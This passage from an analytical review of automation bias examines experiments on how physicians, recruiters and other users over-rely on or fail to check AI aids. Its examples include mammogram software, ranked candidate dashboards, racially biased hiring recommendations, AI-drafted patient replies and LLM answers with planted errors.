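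The effect of bad advice may also depend little on whether it comes from a machine. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which physicians given inaccurate advice performed about 40% worse than those given accurate advice. The result was similar whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

### Looking without taking in

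Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people tend to give less of it to whatever a machine is handling, and they have no reason to change this unless they notice something going wrong. This explains why capable people miss obvious things and why telling them to be careful may do little.

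Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. Three of the four healthcare studies behind the 26% figure gave people only one task, yet the bias still appeared. In Skitka's experiment, the students with the aid paid too little attention to the gauges, but their steering did not improve. They may have made less effort overall instead of moving their attention to another task.

People can also look straight at contrary evidence without noticing it. In one experiment that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, though many of them had looked directly at it. Similarly, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were asked whether the patient had melanoma. Neither experiment involved an automated aid, but they show that a narrow task can keep experts from noticing something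 in front of them. A summary that presents a patient as a melanoma case could plausibly narrow a reader's task in the same way.

A person can therefore make a commission error in at least three ways. They may not check the gauge, they may read it but decide the aid is more likely to be right, or they may look at it without registering what it shows. Making the gauge easier to reach would help mainly in the first case.

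### When it makes sense not to check

Moray and Inagaki (2000) object to calling such behaviour complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that the word blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with several instruments cannot watch all of them all the time, so it makes sense to look most often at the ones most likely to go wrong. Someone who does this perfectly will still miss an occasional fault in a reliable instrument. On this view, a missed fault is evidence of complacency only if researchers also show that the operator checked less often than the risk justified. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may apply to the readers they studied, because it could be rational to treat the absence of marks as informative.

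The argument can be turned into a rule. Let p be the chance that the aid has missed something in a case where it is silent, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds what the aid missed, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

Suppose a miss causes a loss of 500 and a check costs 5. If an aid misses something in 1 of 50 cases it doesn't flag, the expected loss is 500/50 = 10 per case, so checking is worthwhile. If another aid misses something in 1 of 200, the expected loss is 500/200 = 2.5, and checking costs more than it saves. The break-even point is 1 in 100. Over 1,000 unflagged cases, a person who never checks the second aid will make five omission errors and lose 2,500, but checking every case would cost 5,000.

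If a check finds only half of what the aid missed, checking the first aid prevents an expected loss of 5 per case, which only just covers the cost of the check. In that case, it is worth improving the checks before requiring more of them.

An average miss rate can also be misleading. Suppose all the second aid's misses occur in the 10% of cases with handwritten notes. The chance of a miss in those cases is then 1 in 20 and the expected loss is 25, so it makes sense to check all of them and no others. This works only if the reader knows that handwriting is the problem.

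The expected loss depends heavily on p, as the two summary tools in the earlier allergy example show. If missing an allergy is a loss of 500, each summary that mentions no allergy has an expected loss of about 2.8 with the tool that mentions 95% of allergies, and about 21 with the tool that mentions 60%. If checking is a loss of 5, a doctor should accept such a summary from the first tool without checking, but should check one from the second.

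The rule also depends on whose losses are counted. The doctor or recruiter spends time on the check, while the patient or applicant bears most of the loss from a miss. If a recruiter bears only 100 of the 500, even an aid that misses something in 1 of 50 cases gives the recruiter an expected loss of 2, so skipping the check is rational for the recruiter but wasteful overall. A person's behaviour can therefore be rational without being acceptable to the people it affects.

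### Whether people follow the rule

The early experiments were not designed to test this rule, because they set no penalties for errors or checks. The students in Skitka's experiment had little to lose from a missed event. They also underestimated the aid, believing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Since they thought it missed nearly one event in five and could check it with a glance, they had good reason to keep looking at the gauges. They still missed 41% of the unannounced events, which suggests that doubting an aid does not automatically lead people to check it.

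It is less clear whether the more doubtful students checked more. Correlations in a table in Skitka's report indicate that students who estimated a higher failure rate made fewer errors, but the text draws the opposite conclusion. Even if the table is right, checking could have caused the doubts, because the students who checked the gauges most often would also have discovered the most failures.

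The mammogram readers had more trouble keeping track of how often their software missed cancers. It had missed about 30% of the cancers in the earlier trial but missed two-thirds of those in the new set. One in three unmarked cases now had cancer, up from between about one in twelve and one in four in the earlier sets. Alberdi and colleagues deliberately did not tell the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful in the new set because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that experienced readers can fail to notice when the absence of a mark becomes a much less reliable sign that a case is clear.

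People seem to respond to some of the factors in the rule. The medical students in the prescribing experiment spent more time in the drug reference when the software was faulty than when it worked. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on an AI's estimate when they had less time. The rule predicts this, since time pressure makes a careful second look harder. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth than when they had more time.

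The students may have been responding more to the false warnings than to the missing ones, since they can catch a false warning about a safe medicine by looking it up. People tend to react more strongly to a failure they have noticed than to a long run of correct output. They won't notice a missing warning unless they were already checking, so someone who has stopped checking may keep trusting the aid long after its miss rate has become high enough to make checking worthwhile.

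## Experiments with ranked lists and candidate dashboards

A ranked list can hide information without leaving anything out, because people look less at lower items. If nobody opens the file of the applicant in 80th place, that applicant does no better than one the software deleted. Researchers have studied this most closely with search engines, where they can reorder the results and watch what people do. The hiring experiments in this section mostly test how people respond to bad recommendations rather than to missing facts.

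### Being seen and being chosen

People can choose an item only if they look at it. In the simplest model of a ranked list, the chance that someone chooses item i at rank k is therefore

P(choose i) = P(look at rank k) × P(choose i once seen).

Suppose 90% of recruiters read the first application in a list and 30% read the eighth. Recruiters who read the stronger of two applications pick that applicant 60% of the time, and those who read the weaker one pick that applicant 30% of the time. With the weaker applicant first and the stronger one eighth, their chances are

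0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The weaker applicant's chance is 50% higher than the stronger applicant's, even though recruiters who read both files prefer the stronger one. If the two applicants swap places, the stronger one's chance rises to 0.54 and the weaker one's falls to 0.09.

The model can also be used to correct for the position effect. An employer who knows that 30% of recruiters read the eighth file can divide 0.18 by 0.3 to recover the 60%. This works only if rank affects nothing but where people look, so it fails if people also think better of an item because it is near the top.

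### Reordered search results

To find out whether rank does more than direct attention, researchers need to know what people looked at as well as what they chose. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2017, a reprint of a 2005 paper), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked people's eyes during web searches and compared their clicks with manual relevance ratings. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased. The number of clicks on a result is a poor measure of its relevance, but clicks are a better guide to which of two results people prefer. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that preferences inferred from clicks were accurate even between results from successive versions of the same search.

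*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which students worked through ten search tasks with Google's results in their original order, with the top two swapped, or with the whole page reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions under those links were less relevant. Those who got a worse order examined the results more carefully but still did not do as well.

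Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking more than their own evaluation of the alternatives. If so, the simple model is incomplete, because the chance of choosing an item once seen also depends on its rank. Making recruiters open every file would ensure that they look at every candidate, but it would not stop them from thinking less of someone because they are ranked eighth. That tendency resembles the strong form of automation bias.

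The experiment had only 22 undergraduate participants, or about seven for each order, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U. Study Reveals Students' Trust in Google* (2007). As its title indicates, a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found that the trust had weakened but not disappeared.

These students could usually find something useful near the top of the page. A search where only one result will do, and that result is ranked low, is closer to a summary that buries the decisive fact. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, placed the result people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website. These failures were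 omission errors because the result was always on the page.

Newer evidence comes from Timee, a Japanese platform for single-shift jobs, where workers save job listings and get a notification when an employer posts a shift. A system that recommends the listings workers are most likely to save can direct most of their attention to popular listings with few shifts. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2026 experiment with a system that showed workers more of the listings with unfilled shifts. The researchers introduced it in Aomori prefecture and used nearby Iwate as the comparison. More workers were matched with jobs under the new system, while the number of listings workers saved hardly changed. The researchers assigned the system at random, but with only one prefecture in each group, a local event during the experiment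 could also have produced the difference. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of which jobs workers see than for the effect of where those jobs appear in a list.

Many search systems first select a set of candidates quickly and then rank only those. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that how often people see an item depends more on whether it gets into that set than on its rank within it. In the model's terms, the chance of looking at an item outside the set is zero, whatever its merit.

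### A dashboard with three mistakes

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report an experiment at the University of Graz in which participants acted as recruiters using a ranked dashboard. The analysis covered 93 people, 90% of whom were full-time students, mostly in psychology. Ten had some experience of human resources. Each person filled two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility, by choosing five of ten applicants within ten minutes.

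The first screen listed all ten applicants with the software's assessment and a few keywords from each CV. One click took people to a page on each applicant's education, work experience and personality, and from there they could open charts of how well the applicant matched the requirements. A third level held the applicant's conversation with a chatbot about their personality.

For each job, the researchers planted three mistakes that people could discover only by leaving the first screen. The software rated two applicants too highly although they lacked an essential requirement, and rated another too low because it had not recognised the academic title "Magister". The last mistake resembles the problem of missing information, because the score didn't take into account a fact in the application. But the researchers counted only how many of the five suitable applicants each person chose,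 so the results don't show whether people found it harder to choose the underrated applicant than to reject the overrated ones.

Half the design tested aggregation: some people saw a single percentage for each applicant, and others saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. Kupfer and colleagues expected the single percentage to make people check less and choose worse. People who saw it spent less time on the first screen (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job, and 63 compared with 106 for the second), but this may only mean that one number takes less time to read than three. Both groups looked at the deeper levels about as much.

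The two groups also chose about equally well. With the single score, people picked an average of 4.17 suitable applicants for the first job and 4.26 for the second. With three ratings, they picked 4.28 and 4.43. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the second job runs from roughly 0.1 fewer suitable applicants with three ratings to 0.5 more. Separate ratings may therefore have a modest benefit, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate one. Kupfer and colleagues recommend avoiding highly aggregated data, which goes further than their results support.

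The experiment also varied the instructions. One group received only basic information about the dashboard. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the assessments. A third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| Average per person | Basic information (28 people) | Warned about errors (33) | Told they were responsible (32) |
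|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed chart pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed chart pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to visit significantly more chart pages for the first job and spend significantly more time on the chatbot conversations for the second. They also rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group with basic information did, but they did not choose significantly more suitable applicants for either job. A warning that raises confidence without clearly raising accuracy could do harm, because recruiters who feel they have been thorough have less reason to check again.

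The extra checking may have achieved so little because of the kind of page people opened. The charts showed the software's own comparison of the applicant with the job, and the chatbot conversations were about personality. A missing qualification or an unrecognised title would be easiest to spot on the pages that set out applicants' backgrounds, but the warned group visited only slightly more of these, averaging 8.1 compared with 7.4 for the first job and 8.6 compared with 8.3 for the second.

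Telling people about their responsibility made no significant difference to what they checked, how well they chose or how they rated their choices, although those who were told reported feeling more responsible than the others. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory already expect someone to judge their work, which would leave little for the instruction to add. They also cite earlier research in which people did better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result.

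People who checked more chart pages tended to choose more of the suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. This doesn't show that checking caused the better choices, since conscientious or able people may both check more and choose better. Controlling for conscientiousness did not change the effect of the warning on checking, but the researchers did not measure how good people were at judging applications.

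The task may have been too easy to reveal much. Random choices would have yielded an average of 2.5 suitable applicants, but every group averaged more than four. With ten applicants and up to ten minutes, people could review nearly every applicant. An employer with 200 applicants cannot, so a single score could do more harm there than in the Graz experiment.

### Which applicants people opened

A second paper from Graz, *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), examines the order in which people opened applicants' pages. Its 93 participants have the same mean age, spread of ages and mix of students as those in *Check the box!*. The jobs, instructions and planted mistakes also match, and the papers share five authors. The two papers almost certainly report the same experiment with the same students, although Malin and colleagues cite *Check the box!* as previous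 research and discuss why their results differ from it.

The new analysis shows that some people did no checking. The 93 participants made 186 selections, and in 31 of these they never left the first screen. Thirteen people, about one in seven, did this for both jobs, and five others did it for the first job only. None of them made a selection without mistakes.

Malin and colleagues also recorded which applicant each person viewed most. For the first job, 36 people viewed the top-ranked applicant most, and for the second, 20 did. If rank made no difference, the figure would be about nine. Applicants in the last three places received the least attention. Malin and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, a tendency to stay with the option already in place.

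That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because everyone saw the applicants in the same order and the effect of rank can't be separated from the effect of merit. Many people probably also opened the first applicant's pages to learn how the dashboard worked, which would explain why the number fell from 36 to 20 once they had used it. Pan and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving different people the same results in different orders. Malin and colleagues' recommendation to show applicants unranked or in random order remains untested, since nobody in the experiment saw such a list.

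Among people who opened at least one applicant's pages, those who spread their attention evenly tended to choose better, apparently partly because they looked at more pages about applicants' backgrounds and qualifications. Looking at more chatbot conversations was not associated with better choices.

This analysis also provides slightly more evidence that the warning about errors helped. With both jobs combined and the 31 unchecked selections left out, the warned group chose significantly better, by about five percentage points. But the warning may have influenced which selections went unchecked, so leaving them out makes the comparison less fair. Together, the two analyses are consistent with either a small benefit from warnings or no benefit.

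### Recommendations that favour one race

In Graz, a careful person could find the mistakes in a single applicant's file. An unfair ranking can be harder to detect, because each recommendation may look reasonable and the unfairness shows only across many of them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The candidates' names and their memberships in student and cultural groups indicated their race.

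The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. In the first of four rounds, participants chose without recommendations. In the other three, the recommendations were neutral, severely biased or moderately biased. The neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate, while the severely biased AI recommended candidates of only one race. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then used those rates or reversed them to favour non-white candidates.

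Each person had to choose three candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate picked two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often people picked both white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people chose both | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people chose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
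| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias toward non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias toward non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was severely biased, people followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs such as construction manager and about 85% for low-status jobs such as housekeeper. When it was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Wilson and colleagues call this very close adherence, but the experiment was not precise enough to show that people copied the AI exactly. The difference between the 41% without recommendations and the 54% with neutral ones was also not significant, and neither were some of the differences between the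 moderately biased and unbiased conditions.

The 90% figure also needs translating into what happened to a candidate. The researchers excluded rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so each remaining choice came down to leaving out one of the four qualified ones. Without recommendations, each had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, the chance was

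0.90 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.55

for each non-white candidate and about 0.95 for each white one. The gap of 40 percentage points is still very large, but it does not mean that nine in ten non-white candidates lost an interview. An employer choosing only two people to interview might well see a wider gap.

Participants could read all the résumés, so the experiment tests how people respond to bad advice, not whether they notice missing facts. It is an unusual test of bad advice because the four candidates were equally qualified. No single choice was wrong, and a person who used the recommendation to break a tie was not ignoring better evidence. The harm appears when many people break ties the same way. Telling recruiters to check each résumé carefully would not prevent this, because a careful reader would correctly conclude that the recommended candidates were suitable.

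### Why a low opinion of the AI did not always help

After the task, participants rated the recommendations' quality and importance to their decisions. Those who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to a large extent. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both white candidates than they were without recommendations.

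Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common American stereotypes moved choices by only about 4 points on average, while equally severe bias in the opposite direction moved them by about 49 points. In the stereotype-matching condition, white candidates were recommended for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to how easily people recognised the bias. People know the stereotype and can resist a list that fits it, but they are not looking for the reverse. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. On this explanation, how obvious a bias is depends on its familiarity as well as its severity. Real software could easily have unfamiliar biases that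 recruiters would have little reason to look for, such as a preference for a certain file format or for people who list their skills in a certain order.

Another, more mundane explanation is that people who doubt a recommendation have a reason not to rely on it, but their doubt doesn't help them decide whom to choose instead. With four similar résumés and a minute for each, someone who thinks poorly of the AI may still have no other basis for leaving one candidate out. Students in the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues also doubted their aid but still missed many events.

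Both explanations are tentative. The analysis of opinions was exploratory, and the 4 and 49 points come from different participants, who saw opposite directions of bias. Participants also gave only one overall opinion after seeing neutral, moderate and severe recommendations, and may not have known how much these had influenced them.

Half the experiment examined an implicit association test as a possible safeguard. The test uses response speed to measure how strongly people connect race with status. According to the University of Washington, bias fell by 13% when people took the test before choosing. The paper's evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Task order had some effect overall, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% was statistically significant. People's test scores also did not help predict their choices.

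### Convincing rankings and attractive charts

People may also trust a list because most of it looks right. Rezk and colleagues held workshops in which 21 people in Glasgow compared two ways of ranking Wikipedia articles. One matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to infer what the searcher meant. For the search "famous doctor", the neural ranking scored 1 on a standard measure of relevance that runs from 0 to 1, while the keyword ranking scored 0.09. Participants also examined a ranking that the researchers had manipulated. The trust they had built up in the more convincing system made them less critical, and they missed manipulations.

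The workshops had no control group and were not designed to measure the size of this effect. They also concerned trust based on how sensible the results seemed, not on how attractive the screen was. A polished chart might have a similar effect, since people can mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth. Unlike an attractive design, though, good results are some evidence that a system works.

The Graz experiment doesn't resolve this either, because its two displays differed in how much information they gave, not in how attractive they were. A direct test would show people the same rankings in a plain design and a polished one, leave a suitable applicant out of some rankings, and record whether people opened the files as well as how much they trusted the chart.

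### What nobody learns below the cut-off

Recruiters tend to find out when the software recommends an unsuitable applicant, perhaps at the interview or in the first months of employment. But nobody at the company meets a suitable applicant whom the software places below the cut-off, so the company has no evidence of that mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the recruiter sees the top 100, and 60 of those are suitable. The employer can calculate that 60% of the shortlist was suitable. But the 900 hidden applications might include no suitable people, or 300. In the first case the software found every suitable applicant, and in the second it found 60 of 360, or 17%. The employer's records would be the same in both cases. Ten more years of shortlists would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't show what share of the suitable applicants the software found.

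The model from the start of this section leads to the same conclusion. An employer can correct for a low rank by dividing how often recruiters choose an applicant by how often they look at that applicant. Below the cut-off both numbers are zero, so the correction can't be calculated.

The problem gets worse if a supplier trains the software on recruiters' past choices. In the earlier shortlist example, the software put the 40 unreadable files last, and the records would show that recruiters chose nobody from those 40. A system trained on these records could treat an unreadable file as a sign that the candidate is unsuitable, and its next ranking would appear to confirm this.

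Mistakes in rankings based on earlier choices are not always permanent. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. In some markets, people could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The first visitors' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did when the page listed songs in order of downloads, but not when it showed the counts with the songs in a random grid. The paper also cites later research on the same data, which found that the most appealing songs tended to recover as more people made choices.

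The songs could recover because all 48 stayed on the page and some visitors would try one from further down. In a similar experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, language models picked four titles from the list, read the lyrics and could then recommend only those four. A song that no model picked could not be recommended, however good its lyrics were. Applicants ranked below a cut-off are also excluded, permanently if the software ranks them the same way each time.

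The employer has to look at some of the hidden applicants to learn anything about them. If a recruiter reads 60 of the 900 hidden applications, chosen at random, and finds nobody suitable, the employer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the hidden applicants are suitable, which could still be almost 45 people. Reading applications shows only who looks suitable on paper. The employer would have to hire some low-ranked applicants to find out how well they do the job.

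## Experiments with AI-written advice and answers

A ranked list gives a recruiter an order and perhaps a score. An LLM also gives written reasons, which may be harder to dismiss. Only one experiment in this section, on replies to patients' messages, comes close to testing what happens when the AI leaves something out. In most of the others, researchers deliberately put false statements in the AI's output.

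### Six cases, three with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources, but they did not have to use the AI. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

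Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

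These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points.

It is harder to say how much of that loss was harm from the flawed advice and how much was help the physicians missed, because both groups could consult an AI and the trial didn't score physicians working alone. On the unadjusted averages, and with the same assumption, physicians scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors. If they would have scored 75% alone, the flawed advice lowered their score by 13 points, and the other 10 points of the loss were help they missed. If they would have scored 62% alone, the flawed advice did no harm. Some harm seems likely, because the healthcare studies that Goddard and colleagues pooled compared wrong advice with no aid and found more wrong decisions with the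 wrong advice.

The trial also had no comparison group of physicians who hadn't taken the course. It shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but the training may have helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a related trial of warning cues with 72 physicians.

### Drafts that missed an emergency

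In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious faults in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

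In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI-written drafts. At least 13 missed any given fault, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Only one doctor corrected all four.

Together, these figures imply that at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the fault in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those doctors as having checked the reply.

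The misspelling and the vaccination advice were wrong statements. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts mainly left out a warning that the patient needed urgent attention, although the ketoacidosis draft also gave false reassurance. Five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis error. Doctors missed the omissions about as often as the wrong statements, but four drafts are too few for a reliable comparison. The doctors also had the patient's own message, so they could see the symptoms that called for urgent attention. Doctors given a summary instead of the message would not see any symptoms the summary left out.

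Biro and colleagues did not ask a second group of doctors to write their own replies, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. But people can badly misjudge how much an AI helps them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites research by METR, an AI nonprofit, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

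The experiment can't show how often faulty replies reach real patients, partly because health workers don't use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of them. Drafts can also lose information before anyone has recorded it, because a doctor who sends a draft that skips a follow-up question never gets the answer. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that AI drafts often skipped such questions.

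### Length and polish

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues compared people's confidence in an LLM's answers with the model's confidence, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When the answers came with the model's usual explanations, people tended to overestimate their accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

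Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a separate skill from having the right level of confidence overall. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a user who is 70% sure of every answer has the right overall confidence but can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people improved on both measures.

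The result about length is mildly reassuring, since it implies that a short summary should inspire less confidence than a long one. But summaries also tend to be polished, and polish may raise readers' confidence. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of research paper abstracts: the original, an LLM's edit of it, and one the LLM wrote from the full paper. Readers could not reliably tell which was which, but they rated the edited versions highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness.

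The trust rating included statements such as "Based on the abstract, I trust the research", and all three versions described the same research. A better-written abstract therefore apparently made people trust the research more, although the LLM may have changed some of the content as well as the style. Readers gave the lowest ratings to the abstracts that the LLM wrote by itself, which suggests that fluent text does not always persuade people. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model might have done better.

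### One answer instead of many results

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched and compared products using either an ordinary search engine or an LLM-based search tool. The LLM group finished faster, asked fewer but more complex questions and enjoyed the experience more. They chose about as accurately as the other group when the LLM's information was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong, possibly because a page of search results often shows several sources that disagree, while an LLM can merge them into a single account.

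A second experiment added colour-coded highlighting to alert some users to information that might be wrong. These users spotted substantially more of the incorrect information and made better decisions. Highlighting is a promising remedy for false statements, but it can only mark words on the screen, not information the answer leaves out. It might even make people less likely to notice omissions, because they could take unhighlighted text as a sign that the whole answer is safe. Readers in the mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues seemed to find unmarked films reassuring in a similar way.

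The form of the answer may also affect how well people catch errors. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave only instructions, only answers, or both. Spatola's Tech Policy Press article, *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, reports that people came to rely more on assistance designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. Those who had learned to rely on the system were then less able to detect even obvious errors when it gave incorrect guidance. Summaries and shortlists are closer to direct answers than to instructions, because they present a conclusion without taking the reader through the source. If the same pattern holds for them, readers who have relied on many good summaries would be less able to detect errors in a later one.

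### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half the puzzles.

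In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share p of puzzles, the average change in accuracy is therefore

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would raise average accuracy by 5 points. This depends on the puzzles being hard enough that many people fail them alone, and on a wrong answer costing no more than a right one gains.

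The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That is compatible with a loss of only 15 points, because accepting a wrong answer doesn't lower the score of someone who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people with access to a chatbot became more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

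"Surrender" may be too strong a word for what the experiments measured. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, which shows that they often used its answers, but not that they used them without thinking. Some may have tried to follow the chatbot's reasoning and been persuaded. Others may have judged that a chatbot is usually better at puzzles than they are. Wharton Executive Education accepts that deferring to AI can be rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

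### Whether people learn from an AI's mistakes

People do adjust when they see an AI fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram and told them whether each one succeeded. The tool failed once, three times or five times. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

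If the tool worked as often for participants as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants bid less when the tool had failed more often, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. They undervalued the most reliable tool by the widest margin, which is the opposite of overreliance. Part of the gap may reflect doubts about their own ability to write the prompts.

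Those participants learned about every failure, but in a larger experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*, people had to spot the errors themselves. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten figures, with the relevant table on the same screen. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven.

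Beck and colleagues suggest that people already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure afresh. Some may also have missed the early errors and so had nothing to learn from. Detection depended heavily on the kind of error. People caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for which figures count.

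Errors of the last kind are most like missing information. Readers can spot a swapped digit by comparing it with the table next to it, but a figure that breaks the rules matches the table, so they have to know what should be there instead, though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

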